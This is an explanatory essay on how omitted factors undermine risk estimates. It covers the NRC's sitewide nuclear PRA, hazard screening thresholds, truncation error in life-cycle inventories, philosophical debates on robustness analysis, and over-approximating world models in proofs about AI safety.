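The tank engineers hoped to prove limits that hold whatever the cause. Engineers who can't do that often decide a model is large enough when the next item would contribute less than some threshold, such as 1% of the total. This rule limits the size of each omission but not the number of omissions. If an analyst leaves out *n* items, each smaller than *t*, their total is less than *n* × *t*, but the analyst usually doesn't know *n*.

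Leaving out every item below a threshold can omit a large total even when the contributions shrink steadily. Suppose the largest item contributes 1, and an analyst works from largest to smallest, stopping at the first item that contributes less than 0.01. If each item contributes half as much as the one before, the eighth is the first below the threshold, at about 0.008, and all the later items together add another 0.008. If the contributions are instead 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the 101st is the first below the threshold, but items 101 to 1,000 add up to about 2.3, more than twice the largest item. The rule works in the first case because the analyst knows how quickly the contributions shrink.

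### One nuclear site, enlarged step by step

In 2011 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) directed its staff to assess the risk from an entire nuclear site, with two nearly identical reactors, two connected pools of spent fuel and a store of fuel in dry casks. The agency's introduction to the work, *Level 3 PRA Project*, describes three levels of analysis. Level 1 estimates the *core damage frequency*, the yearly rate of accidents that damage a reactor's core. Level 2 estimates how much radioactive material escapes, and Level 3 estimates the resulting deaths, illnesses and costs.

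The NRC's 1986 safety goals concern Level 3. One goal is that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of fatal cancer that people nearby face from other causes. The NRC translates this into a yearly risk of 2 in a million. For Level 1, it uses a benchmark of 100 core damage accidents per million reactor-years.

The first table describes the plant as it was in 2012. It combines figures from Sancaktar, Ball and colleagues (2023), in *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project, Volume 4*, with later figures for shutdown and spent fuel. "Internal events" are accidents that begin with equipment failures, operators' mistakes or a loss of outside power. Core damage is counted per million years for one reactor, and cancer risk is the yearly chance of death, in billionths, for a person living within 10 miles.

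| Added to the model (2012 plant) | Core damage added | Core damage so far | Cancer risk so far | Times below the cancer goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal events and floods | 65 | 65 | 26 | 77 |
| Fires | 61 | 126 | 51 | 39 |
| Earthquakes | 11 | 137 | 59 | 34 |
| High winds | 14 | 151 | 65 | 31 |
| Internal events during shutdown | 13 | 153 | 65 | 31 |
| Spent fuel pools | None | 153 | 66 | 30 |

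The first four rows are per year of operation. The reactor runs about 93% of the time, so the last two rows convert the earlier totals to calendar years before adding to them. The conversion lowers those totals by about 7%, which is why adding shutdown barely changes them.

The conclusion that the plant has a substantial margin on cancer risk held at every step, although the margin fell by more than half. The conclusion about core damage reversed at the second step. The plant was within the benchmark of 100 when only internal events and floods were counted, but adding fires raised its figure to 126. The plant clearly met the NRC's other health goal, which concerns deaths from radiation soon after an accident, at every step because most people would have time to evacuate.

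The plant has since installed better seals on its coolant pumps and acquired portable equipment to keep the fuel cool if the site loses power. Sancaktar and colleagues re-evaluated the risks with these changes. For risks during shutdown, Wood, Kuritzky and colleagues (2025) re-evaluated only the effect of the portable equipment and related emergency measures (*U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project, Volume 5*).

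| Added to the model (re-evaluated plant) | Core damage added | Core damage so far | Cancer risk so far | Times below the cancer goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal events and floods | 27 | 27 | 10 | 206 |
| Fires | 53 | 80 | 32 | 63 |
| Earthquakes | 8.5 | 89 | 38 | 53 |
| High winds | 4.8 | 93 | 40 | 50 |
| Internal events during shutdown | 6.3 | 93 | 40 | 51 |

Both conclusions now hold throughout, but the one about cancer risk is more secure. It would take more than 75 further omissions as large as fires to use up the margin on cancer risk, while two more the size of high winds would push core damage past its benchmark. The improvement also depends on how reliably the staff would use the portable equipment. For shutdown, Wood and colleagues put the equipment's chance of failure at 0.3, based on expert judgment, and gave the same figure to a backup way of cooling the reactor. Raising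 both to 0.5 would shrink the reduction in core damage from 49% to 37%.

The ranking of hazards changed too. For the 2012 plant, internal events caused slightly more core damage than fires. The new equipment cut core damage from internal events by more than half but from fires by only 13%, so fires now cause about twice as much as internal events. Earthquakes caused less core damage than high winds for the 2012 plant but posed a greater cancer risk. In the re-evaluation, they rank higher on both measures.

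Simulating the accidents for longer also made a large difference. For the re-evaluated plant, simulating each accident for about two days puts the cancer risk 150 times below the goal, but simulating it for seven days puts the risk only 50 times below. Most containment failures happen late, so the shorter simulations miss many of them. However, the seven-day simulations generally leave out late repairs and venting of the containment, so they may overstate the risk.

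### Shutdown, spent fuel and the second reactor

An analysis that leaves out shutdown underestimates a reactor's risk. The 2012 figures imply that, per hour, internal events are roughly three times as likely to damage the core during shutdown as during operation. One reason is that some of the safety equipment is out of service for maintenance.

The NRC never calculated the risk from fires, earthquakes and high winds during shutdown. If they raise the cancer risk in the same proportion during shutdown as during operation, the 2012 plant's total would be about 28 times below the goal instead of 30. This estimate relies on the resemblance assumption that economists use for unmeasured variables, and the assumption could be wrong here. For example, workers doing maintenance may start fires that would not occur during operation.

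The spent fuel pools add only about 1% to one reactor's cancer risk. NRC's *Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project Documentation (Volume 6)* (2025) finds that earthquakes are the main cause and that most of the radiation exposure comes from people returning to land after decontamination.

The second reactor is harder to include because one event can damage both. Simply adding the two core damage frequencies would count those accidents twice, so Cooper, Sancaktar and colleagues (2025), in *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project*, subtract them once:

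site frequency = first reactor + second reactor − both together

Cooper and Kuritzky (2026), in *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*, estimate that accidents damaging both reactors during operation would occur 13 times per million years. If each reactor has 151 damaging accidents per million years, the site frequency is 151 + 151 − 13 = 289, since accidents that damage both reactors would otherwise be counted twice. Cooper and Kuritzky use a lower figure of 125 for each reactor, which gives 237.

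If the two reactors failed independently, the chance of damage to both in the same year would be about 0.00015 × 0.00015, or 0.02 in a million. The estimate of 13 in a million is over 500 times higher, mainly because an earthquake shakes both reactors at once and identical parts can fail for the same reason. The ranking of hazards also changes. Fires cause about two-fifths of the core damage at one reactor but only 2% of the accidents that damage both, since most fires stay in one plant. The share caused by earthquakes rises from about 7% to 53%.

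Studying each part of the site separately can also miss competition for resources. In *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*, Cooper, Wagner and colleagues (2026) examined an earthquake strong enough to damage both reactors and drain water from the pools. The staff would have about 10 hours to start refilling the pools and 22 hours to start cooling the reactors' containment buildings. Both jobs need the same portable pumps, water supplies and people. But simultaneous releases from the reactors and pools in this scenario add less than 0.1 in a billion to the yearly cancer risk, because such an earthquake is rare.

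The NRC did not calculate the total risk for the site. Its staff had not modeled some combinations, such as an accident at one reactor and both pools, and thought the total would provide no new insight. Doubling the 2012 figure for one reactor and adding the risk from the pools gives a rough cancer risk of 131 in a billion, about one-fifteenth of the goal. This assumes that the harm from simultaneous accidents is the sum of the harm from each, which Cooper, Sancaktar and colleagues found to be a reasonable and somewhat cautious approximation.

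The margin on cancer risk therefore survives every enlargement for which figures are available, but it doesn't cover everything that could happen at the site. For example, the NRC left terrorism and sabotage out of the study, and an attacker could combine failures that would rarely coincide by chance.

### When a dropped hazard outweighs those kept

Analysts also drop many natural hazards before they build the detailed models. For older reactors, they typically dropped a hazard if it would cause less than one core damage accident per million years. That cutoff is 1% of the benchmark of 100 and a small part of the 2012 plant's total of 151. But eight dropped hazards at 0.9 each would add 7.2, enough to take the re-evaluated plant past the benchmark.

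The same threshold makes less sense for newer designs. Fiely, Gaussa and colleagues (2026) report in *Screening of Other External Hazards* that internal events typically cause at least ten times less core damage in these plants than in older ones. They give these estimates for the Westinghouse AP1000.

| Hazard | Core damage per million years |
|---|---|
| Internal events | 0.4 |
| Floods | 0.2 |
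| Fires | 0.7 |
| Earthquakes (an allowance) | 0.9 |
| Total | 2.2 |

A hazard at 0.95 would pass the old test, although it is larger than any hazard in the table and more than twice the risk from internal events. Three such hazards together would exceed the total. The NRC therefore advises analysts to adjust the threshold to the plant's own risk. For a plant where internal events cause about one accident per million years, the threshold falls to about 0.01.

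Under the lower threshold, analysts can no longer ignore some hazards they used to leave out. Solar storms stronger than the one in March 1989 occur about once in 50 years. Fiely and colleagues assume that such a storm cuts off outside power, and that a new plant then has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of core damage. This gives up to 0.02 accidents per million years, twice the new threshold. A more extreme flare could also damage the plant's control systems. None has been recorded in 400 years of observations, so Fiely and colleagues use a standard statistical formula that counts zero events as half an event, which gives a frequency of 0.5/400 per year. This estimate depends as much on the length of the record as on the behavior of the sun.

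Their meteorite figures show another weakness in screening. They divide meteorites into 17 size ranges and estimate how often each would cause damaging winds or a direct hit at a given plant. The total is about 0.06 per million years, well above the threshold of 0.01. Sixteen of the ranges are individually below the threshold, but together they add up to about 0.035. Fiely and colleagues correctly compare the total with the threshold, but an analyst who screened each range separately would drop more than half of the risk while still following the rule.

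Fiely and colleagues, who work for Westinghouse, think the lower threshold creates a lot of work for little benefit. They suggest setting it at 1% of the risk from all hazards, which would be about 0.02 for the AP1000. They would also exclude events that devastate a continent or the whole planet, such as the impact of a meteorite more than 1.5 km wide, because damage to a reactor would hardly matter in comparison. This is reasonable for engineers deciding how to improve a design, since a more exact meteorite frequency wouldn't help them. But an analyst stating the plant's total risk still needs to include an upper limit on the combined risk from everything dropped.

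Analysts could calculate part of that limit by adding up the estimates they used to justify each exclusion. The sum would cover the hazards they considered and excluded, but not those they never thought of.

### Emissions hidden in the supply chain

Researchers who measure the environmental impact of products face the same problem. A *life-cycle inventory* lists the resources used and the pollution released in making, using and disposing of a product. In the conventional method, called process analysis, the researcher starts with the factory, adds its suppliers, then their suppliers, and so on. A steel part, for example, leads to a steelworks, then to an iron mine, then to the maker of the mine's trucks. The chain has no natural end, so the researcher must cut it off somewhere.

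Suppose a researcher leaves out every flow that contributes less than 1% of a product's emissions. If there are sixty such flows and each contributes 0.5%, they add up to 30%, so the inventory totals 70 units when the true figure is 100. Checking each omitted flow against the inventory total would not reveal the problem, because 0.5/70 is about 0.7%, which is still below the 1% cutoff.

Lenzen (2000), in *Errors in Conventional and Input-Output-based Life-Cycle Inventories*, called the missing part *truncation error* and found that it can be on the order of 50%, depending on the product. To avoid it, Lenzen recommended a *hybrid* inventory, which uses detailed process analysis for the most important processes and an *input-output table* for the rest. The table records how much each industry in an economy buys from every other.

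The table can cover an endless supply chain because the same purchasing pattern applies at every tier. Let the matrix *A* hold the inputs each industry needs per dollar of output, and let *y* be the product. The output required from all industries is then:

*y* + *Ay* + *A*²*y* + *A*³*y* + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*y*

Here *I* is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number 1. Each term on the left adds one more tier of suppliers, and the formula on the right is their sum. Multiplying each industry's output by its emissions per dollar gives total emissions.

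How much a process inventory misses depends on how quickly emissions fall from one tier to the next. In a simple example, each tier emits a fixed fraction *r* of what the tier before it emits. A researcher who includes the factory, its suppliers and their suppliers then misses a fraction *r*³ of total emissions.

| Fraction *r* | Share of emissions missed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% |
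| 0.7 | 34% |

In a real table, the *dominant eigenvalue* of *A* plays the role of *r*. It is the factor by which the tiers eventually shrink.

### Disputes over the missing share

Input-output tables introduce their own error because they group different products into one industry. Suppose a table combines cheap basic chemicals with expensive specialty ones, and the basic chemicals cause far more emissions per dollar. A product made with the specialty chemicals will then look dirtier than it is. Yang and colleagues (2017) compared this *aggregation error* with truncation error and concluded that a hybrid inventory is not necessarily more accurate than a process one.

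*Hybrid life cycle assessment (LCA) will likely yield more accurate results*, a reply to Yang and colleagues, argues that their result depends on an unrealistic test system. The reply builds an alternative economy whose dominant eigenvalue is close to those of real economies, unlike that of Yang and colleagues' system. There, truncation error is larger than aggregation error. This is a good reason to doubt the original comparison, since a supply chain that shrinks too quickly understates truncation error. But truncation error may not be the larger of the two for every product, because aggregation error depends on how unusual the product is within its industry.

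Estimates of truncation error are also uncertain because nobody has a complete process inventory to check them against. Ward, Wenz and colleagues (2018), in *Truncation Error Estimates in Process Life Cycle Assessment Using Input-Output Analysis*, point out that most estimates rely on an artificially constructed complete system. They applied different estimation methods to the same input-output data and found that the choice of method could significantly change the estimate. Differences between databases also mattered, such as whether the process inventory left out services. So Lenzen's 50% shows how large the error can be, but researchers shouldn't use it as a standard correction.

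Ward and colleagues also found that stricter cut-offs reduced the truncation error only slightly. A researcher who lowered the threshold from 1% to 0.5% might see little change in the total and conclude that the inventory was nearly complete, even though it still left out many smaller flows.

### An independent total

Researchers can estimate how much a process inventory leaves out, without identifying each missing flow, by comparing it with a table of the same economy built from industries' reported purchases and emissions. Industries report these regardless of which suppliers the inventory follows. If the table puts a product's emissions at 100 units and the inventory finds 70, the difference of 30 is an estimate of the missing part, though it also includes the table's own errors.

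The NRC staff had a partial equivalent when they estimated how often one event would damage both reactors. They reviewed the sequences of failures that made up about 95% of one reactor's core damage frequency, then scaled up the result to allow for the rest. They could do this because they already had the total from the single-reactor models. But that total covered only the hazards in those models, so it could not reveal a hazard that all of them had left out.

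No independent source gives the site's true core damage frequency, and its operating record is a very weak check because the accidents are rare. At 151 accidents per million years, two reactors that each ran for 40 years would have about a 99% chance of avoiding core damage. If omitted hazards made the true rate ten times higher, the chance would still be about 89%.

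## How much agreement between models counts as evidence

Engineers without an independent total or a long accident record may have only a set of models that all lead to the same conclusion. Scientists in many fields treat such agreement as a reason for confidence. Philosophers of science call this practice *robustness analysis* and have argued for decades about whether the agreement is evidence about the world and, if so, how strong.

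### Predators, prey and poison

The argument began in 1966 with the population biologist Richard Levins. He worried that every usable model of an ecosystem simplifies it, so a result could come from the simplifications instead of the biology. He proposed building several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, quotes his summary of the idea: "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." If the models still gave similar results, those results would not depend much on the details of any one model.

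The standard example is a pair of equations by Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra for *x* prey and *y* predators:

growth of prey = α*x* − β*xy*

growth of predators = −γ*y* + δ*xy*

Prey multiply at rate α, and predators die at rate γ. The other two terms describe hunting, which removes prey and feeds predators. Over a full cycle, the average numbers are γ/δ prey and α/β predators. If α is 0.5, β is 0.01, γ is 0.3 and δ is 0.001, the averages are 300 prey and 50 predators.

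A poison that kills both species at a rate of 0.1 lowers α to 0.4 and raises γ to 0.4. The averages become 400 prey and 40 predators, so the poison helps the prey by killing the animals that eat them. Biologists call this the Volterra principle. Fishing acts like the poison, which may explain why predatory fish became more common in the Adriatic Sea during the First World War, when people fished less.

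The equations assume that prey can't hide. When modelers changed them to let prey take cover, the principle still followed. Levins would count that as a reason to believe the principle.

### Is agreement evidence at all?

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement between models is not an observation of nature, since deriving the same result from a second set of equations adds no new data. They also pointed out that Levins's models can't be independent, because he requires them to share an assumption. If that assumption produces the result, finding the result in one model makes it more likely to appear in the next.

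Weisberg (2006) answered in *Robustness Analysis* that comparing models identifies the core structure that produces their shared result. For the Volterra principle, that structure is that more prey increase the predators' growth, while more predators reduce the prey's growth. Weisberg calls the outcome a robust theorem, which has the form "other things being equal, if the core structure is present, the result follows." Biologists can check separately whether real species have the core structure, so the theorem can support a prediction that nobody has tested directly.

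The weak point of a safety claim is the condition "other things being equal". The tank engineers could derive a robust theorem from M1 to M4 that, other things being equal, a valve that closes as the water rises keeps the tank from overflowing. The theorem may well be true, but it assumes that the upstream gate doesn't change.

Dethier argues in *The Unity of Robustness* that the same factors determine how much agreement confirms a result, whether the agreement is between models or between experiments. One of those factors is whether the models could all be wrong for the same reason.

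### A ceiling on confidence

The philosopher William Wimsatt argued for the value of agreement between methods. If *n* methods each mislead with probability *p*, independently of one another, the chance that they all mislead is *p*ⁿ. With four methods and a *p* of 0.2, that chance is 0.0016. But models of the same system often share omissions, which can cause them to mislead together.

Suppose the engineers start with even odds that the tank can never overflow. If that is true, every model they build will agree. If it is false, there is a 0.3 chance that all the models share the omission that hides the overflow, so they agree anyway. Otherwise, each model wrongly agrees with probability 0.2, independently of the rest. The chance that *n* models agree although the tank can overflow is then:

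0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2ⁿ

By Bayes' rule, the probability that the tank is safe is 0.5 divided by the sum of 0.5 and half this number. The table's last column gives this probability if the models could not share a fatal omission.

| Models that agree | Probability of safety | With no shared omission possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.77 | Above 0.9999 |

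The second model raises the probability by 0.06 and the third by just over 0.01, and no number of further models can raise it above 0.77. Once independent mistakes are unlikely to explain the agreement, the remaining doubt comes from the shared omission, and adding another model with the same omission does not reduce that doubt.

For a prior probability *p* and a chance *s* of a shared omission if the conclusion is false, the ceiling is:

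*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *s*)

The 0.2 does not appear in this formula, so changing it would not move the ceiling. If each model wrongly agreed with probability 0.8 instead, the engineers would need more models to get close to 0.77. Their confidence would be 0.73 after ten models and 0.76 after twenty.

| Chance of a shared omission | Ceiling from a prior of 0.5 | Ceiling from a prior of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
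| 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.968 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.989 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

In the earlier calculation, a plateau multiplied the odds of a decisive omission by *q*, the chance that the search would miss it. Here *q* cannot be lower than *s*, the chance that the models share the omission. To reduce the odds from even to one in a million through agreement alone, the engineers would need *s* to be at most about one in a million, and it is hard to see how they could justify that figure.

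Real models also raise false alarms. Suppose each model of a safe tank has a 5% chance of wrongly predicting an overflow, independently of the others. The probability that the tank is safe then peaks at 0.74 after three models agree that it is, and falls to 0.67 after ten and 0.54 after twenty. Twenty models with independent errors would probably produce at least one false alarm, so perfect agreement begins to suggest that something they share prevents them from predicting any overflow.

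### Parker and Dethier on climate models

Climate scientists often report that all their models agree on some projection. Parker (2011), in *When Climate Models Agree*, considered three things this agreement might show:

- The projection is probably true. This follows if at least one of the models is likely to be right about it, since they all give the same answer.
- Scientists should be significantly more confident in the projection. This requires agreement to be substantially more likely if the projection is true than if it is false.
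- The claim to have evidence for the projection is more secure, because it would survive the failure of some of the assumptions behind it.

Parker concluded that scientists could not establish any of the three for interesting projections of long-term climate change. The models leave out processes that may matter and often idealize others in the same way. When one model gets something wrong, another is more likely to get it wrong too. Parker claims only that the value of agreement as evidence is largely unknown, not that agreement counts against a projection.

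Dethier replied in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling* that this requires too much of the models. One model's result would count against a hypothesis it supports only if the model were worse than a coin flip at answering a yes-or-no question. Omissions and idealizations make a model imprecise, but they rarely make it that bad, and scientists who test their models against observations would probably notice if they did.

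Dethier allows for the models' similarity with a formula adapted from the philosopher Wayne Myrvold. The strength of a result is how many times more likely it is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For several models:

combined strength = (strength of model 1 × strength of model 2 × …) ÷ similarity penalty

The penalty measures how much better the models' tendency to agree is explained if the hypothesis is false than if it is true. In Dethier's example, ten models each have a strength of 1.5, and the penalty is 5. Dividing 1.5¹⁰, which is about 58, by the penalty gives a combined strength of about 12, enough to raise a probability of 0.5 to above 0.9. Weak, related models can therefore provide strong evidence together.

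The example depends on how the penalty changes with the number of models. If it stayed at 5, twenty models would have a combined strength of 665. In the tank calculation, each model has a strength of 1/0.44, or about 2.3, but the penalty grows from 1.7 for two models to 18 for five and about 1,100 for ten. This growth cancels almost everything the later models add, so the combined strength never exceeds 3.3.

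Dethier accepts that collecting more models with the same defects won't settle a question, but cites evidence that when climate models get a prediction wrong, they tend to get it wrong in different ways. If so, unanimous error is less likely than Parker's critique might suggest, at least for quantities that scientists can compare with observations, which they can't do for an accident that has never happened.

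Dethier instead thinks agreement fails because it can't help us choose between overlapping answers. If every model puts climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide, between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, every model also puts it between 1 and 5 °C. Agreement gives no reason to prefer the narrower range, and most open questions in climate science are about ranges. "Can the tank overflow?" has only two answers, so it is the sort of question Dethier thinks agreement can help with. Agreement doesn't help in the same way with the size of the safety margin. M1 to M4 all predict a peak below 8 m, but they also all predict one below 10 m, so the engineers have to look at the actual predicted heights.

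### Ruling out rival explanations

Schupbach thinks philosophers were wrong to look for independence. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains from one plant jiggling in water, and suspected that their unusual size and shape caused the motion. But pollen from other plants moved too. Brown then found that powdered minerals also moved, which ruled out a life force in the grains. Later experimenters changed the liquid, the container and the lighting. Einstein explained the motion in 1905 as the effect of moving molecules in the liquid, and the physicist Jean Perrin cited the series of experiments in support.

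These experiments were far from independent, since many differed in a single respect and a flaw in one would probably have affected the next. According to Schupbach, each one helped because it ruled out a particular rival explanation. A new test is useful if the favored explanation makes the same result nearly certain and a surviving rival makes it very unlikely. How much the test helps depends on how plausible the rival was beforehand and how well it fitted the earlier results.

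Suppose that after M3 the engineers assign a probability of 0.60 to the tank being safe, 0.15 to an overflow caused by a slow sensor, and 0.25 to an overflow from any other cause. M4 includes the slow sensor and still predicts no overflow. If M4 was certain to detect an overflow caused by the sensor and certain to miss one from any other cause, the probability that the tank is safe rises to 0.60/0.85, or 0.71. If the engineers had initially assigned only 0.01 to an overflow caused by the sensor, and still 0.60 to safety, the probability of safety would have risen only to 0.61.

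The probability of an overflow from some other cause also rises, from 0.25 to 0.29. Schupbach groups all the alternatives that the new test does not target into a "catch-all" hypothesis. A catch-all can include causes that nobody has thought of. If these predict agreement as well as safety does, ruling out a rival raises their probability in the same proportion as safety's.

### Witnesses in two rooms

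Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts that this account fits Brown's experiments but doubts that it works for many models. Moving molecules can explain why grains jiggle, but the safety of a real tank can't by itself explain why a computer program predicts no overflow. The explanation must add that the models are good enough to show whether the tank is safe, and for the right reasons.

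Agreement between two models is hard to count as evidence when the models contradict each other, for example by using incompatible formulas for how clouds form. If the difference matters, at most one model can be right for the right reasons, so the models can't be agreeing because both are reliable. If the difference doesn't matter, both models were bound to give the same result, so the second could not have ruled anything out. One of these problems applies even if a scientist doesn't know whether the difference matters.

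Harris compares the two situations to questioning people about a murder. In Room A, only one person saw it and the rest are guessing, so each matching answer helps by making it more likely that the real witness has spoken. In Room B, either everyone saw it or nobody did, and they have all committed to giving the same answer, so the answers after the first add no evidence.

The strength of the evidence from agreement in Room A depends on how likely it is that someone there saw the murder. Suppose there are four equally likely suspects and ten people in the room, one of whom saw the murder while the other nine guess at random. If the first five people asked name the same suspect, the probability of that suspect's guilt rises from 25% to 62.5%. After nine matching answers it is 92.5%, and after ten it is 100%. But if there is only an even chance that anyone in the room saw the murder, ten matching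 answers raise it only to 62.5%. Similarly, modelers usually don't know whether any of their models contains the factor that decides the outcome. Harris makes the related point that adding models should raise confidence only if modelers know something about how well their models cover the plausible possibilities.

Harris's dilemma is less of a problem for the tank because the engineers don't need M3 and M4 to be right for the same reasons. They need M4 to represent the slow sensor well enough that it would have predicted an overflow if the sensor could cause one. M4's prediction of no overflow is then evidence that the sensor can't cause one, even if M3 is wrong to treat the sensor as instantaneous.

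### Evidence that reaches a prediction indirectly

Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, defends a more modest benefit. Suppose a modeler derives a result from a core and three simplifications, then derives it again without one of them. The modeler should become more confident that the result depends on the core and stop attributing it to the dropped simplification. If the modeler already thought that simplification was irrelevant, the new derivation adds almost nothing.

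McLoone, Orzack and Sober objected in 2025 that a derivation is a matter of logic, so a perfect reasoner would know its outcome beforehand and learn nothing from it. Lehtinen replied that real modelers are not perfect reasoners and often can't tell what their equations imply until they work it out.

Lehtinen also criticizes Schupbach for assuming that the favored explanation makes the next agreement nearly certain, which Lehtinen thinks restricts the account to trivial changes. This criticism seems too harsh in the sensor example. The engineers expected M4 to agree if the tank was safe, but they saw a 15% chance that it would not, so they learned something when it agreed.

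*Allocating confirmation with derivational robustness* (Lehtinen, 2016) concedes to Orzack and Sober that robustness does not strengthen the direct evidence for a result. But evidence can also support a result indirectly. Climate models that include rising carbon dioxide reproduce the measured warming and also predict further warming. If both results survive changes to the models' other assumptions, both probably depend on the core assumptions the models share, so measurements of past warming support the prediction. Runs without the added carbon dioxide strengthen the case, because they fail to reproduce the observed warming of about 1 °C.

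By this reasoning, the tank engineers could use years of ordinary water levels as evidence about a storm only if the same parts of the system control the water level in both conditions. In the example they don't, because the gate stays shut in ordinary weather.

Lehtinen (2024) recognizes in *Derivational Robustness and Independence* that even when models agree, the result may depend on a false assumption they all share, and they may all omit a cause that matters in reality. Lehtinen therefore claims only that robustness raises confidence by some amount, possibly a small one. In Lehtinen's view, modelers could reach high confidence only by showing that the result does not depend on any of their false assumptions.

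### Moving the ceiling

The models in a nested sequence all leave out whatever nobody has added yet. They will all produce the same result whether or not such an omission is fatal, so their agreement is not evidence that it is harmless. Rival models from different teams may share fewer omissions, but teams that learned from the same textbooks and past accidents can still overlook the same things, as can AI analysts built on the same language model.

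Suppose the engineers split the 0.3 chance of a shared omission into 0.12 for an upstream gate, 0.08 for a blocked outlet, and 0.10 for something they haven't thought of. They have already run enough models to reach the ceiling. The table shows what happens as they add factors, assuming every new model still predicts no overflow and would certainly have revealed an overflow caused by the factor it adds.

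| Next addition | Remaining chance of a shared omission | Probability of safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Ten minor factors, such as evaporation | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| The gate | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| A blocked outlet | 0.10 | 0.91 |

Adding the ten minor factors lengthens the plateau but doesn't change the probability, because the engineers never suspected that leaving any of them out would hide an overflow. Adding the gate raises the probability to 0.85 if the model still predicts no overflow, but in the original example it predicts one.

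An addition must also be able to reveal the problem it targets. Adding the gate to a model without the storm reveals nothing, so the probability of safety stays at 0.77. If the model of the gate has an 80% chance of revealing an overflow the gate would cause, the remaining chance of a shared omission falls to about 0.20 instead of 0.18, and the probability of safety rises to 0.83.

The last 0.10 is harder to reduce because the engineers can't choose an addition that targets something they haven't thought of. To reduce it, they need evidence other than agreement between models, such as measurements from real storms or a proved limit on the water level.

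## Enlarging the world model of an AI system under a safety proof

The tank engineers could guard against omissions nobody had thought of by proving a limit on the water level. Researchers who want to prove an AI system safe can do something similar with its world model. They can name missing variables, add them and prove the safety specification again. Or they can leave omitted influences unnamed, let them take any value in a set, and prove the specification for the whole set. If the set includes everything that can really happen, the world model is an over-approximation.

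### Naming influences or bounding them

In this constructed example, an AI system controls the outlet of a tank that overflows at 10 m. The water starts at 6 m or lower, and a river raises it by 0.5 m every hour. At the start of each hour, the system checks the level. If the water is above 6 m, the system opens the outlet, which drains 1.0 m over the hour. Otherwise, it keeps the outlet shut. The level never exceeds 6.5 m, because it falls whenever the outlet is open.

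Suppose the engineers add rain, which contributes up to 0.1 m an hour, and then a leaking canal, which contributes up to another 0.1 m. New proofs put the highest level at 6.6 m and then 6.7 m. The verdict stays the same, but neither proof covers influences the engineers have not named.

The engineers could instead assume that all omitted influences together add between 0 and *W* meters in any hour, and that the amount can change from hour to hour. If *W* is at most 0.5, the open outlet keeps up with the incoming water, and the level never exceeds 6.5 + *W* meters. If *W* is larger, the highest possible level after *n* hours is 7.0 + *n* × (*W* − 0.5) meters.

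| *W* (meters an hour) | What the engineers can prove |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | The level never exceeds 6.7 m |
| 0.5 | The level never exceeds 7.0 m |
| 0.6 | No overflow for 29 hours |
| 1.0 | No overflow for 5 hours |
| 3.5 | Nothing, since the tank could overflow in the first hour |

The proof for *W* = 0.5 covers the rain, the canal and up to 0.3 m an hour from anything else. Only the size of the effect matters, not its cause. For example, a blocked outlet has the same effect as an extra 1.0 m an hour, so the proof for *W* = 1.0 covers it. Because the amount can change every hour, the set also includes influences that respond to the AI system, such as human drivers who become more aggressive around self-driving cars.

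The proof carries over to every model in the set because, whatever the system does, the real next state is always one of the next states that the over-approximation allows. Hour by hour, the real history is therefore one of the histories that the over-approximation allows. If none of those histories includes an overflow, the real history doesn't either. *Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1994 paper by Clarke, Grumberg and Long for this principle. The principle works only for proofs that something cannot happen. A proof that the system *can* reach some good outcome might rely on a history that is possible in the model but not in the world.

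The engineers must still show that the set is wide enough. If an upstream gate adds 0.8 m an hour on top of the rain and the canal, the omitted influences total 1.0 m an hour, and the tank overflows after six hours. The proof for *W* = 0.5 is still valid, but it does not apply to this tank. To justify a value of *W*, the engineers need evidence from outside the proof. If all the water enters through a channel that can raise the level by at most 0.9 m an hour, including the river's 0.5 m, then *W* = 0.4 covers everything upstream, but not a blocked outlet.

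Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to over-approximate all relevant effects where feasible. Because people are hard to predict, they suggest defining a set of possible human behaviors and requiring the verifier to check the specification against each one. At the far end of their scale, the specification must hold in every possible world, so no omission can matter. No such proof exists for the tank, because in some possible world all the water arrives at once.

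Even a useful set can be wide enough to rule out good options. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes testing whether a virus could infect people by checking each of its proteins against every protein on the surface of human cells. The test would reject any virus with a protein that could help it enter a cell, including some viruses used in helpful gene therapies.

### Valid proofs about incomplete rules

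Pan and colleagues built an AI system that learns the rules of unfamiliar video games by playing them. It writes the rules as code, then proves statements about them in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The researchers tested it on two game levels that they had made impossible to win by setting the move budgets to 18 and 35, each one less than the minimum needed to win.

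The system proved both levels impossible in all three of its attempts at each, and Lean accepted all six proofs. But two of the proofs overstated the minimum budget needed to win, giving 20 instead of 19 and 47 instead of 36, because the learned rules omitted moves needed to win at the true minimum. Both levels were still impossible at the budgets tested. If the second level's budget had been 40, however, the same rules would have allowed a valid proof that the level was impossible, even though a player could win with 36.

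The researchers then told the system only that a lower-cost win existed. It ran more experiments and found its mistakes. In one level, the player's block could collect fuel by growing onto it. In the other, terrain had stopped a shot, which the system had attributed to limited range. With the corrected rules, the system proved the right cost for the first level. The cost it proved for the second was one unit too high because it counted the winning move, which is free.

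This is the method of adding variables and redoing the proof, and it worked within four more attempts. But the system resumed its search because someone who knew the true cost told it that its bound was wrong, and nobody can give that feedback about an accident that has never happened.

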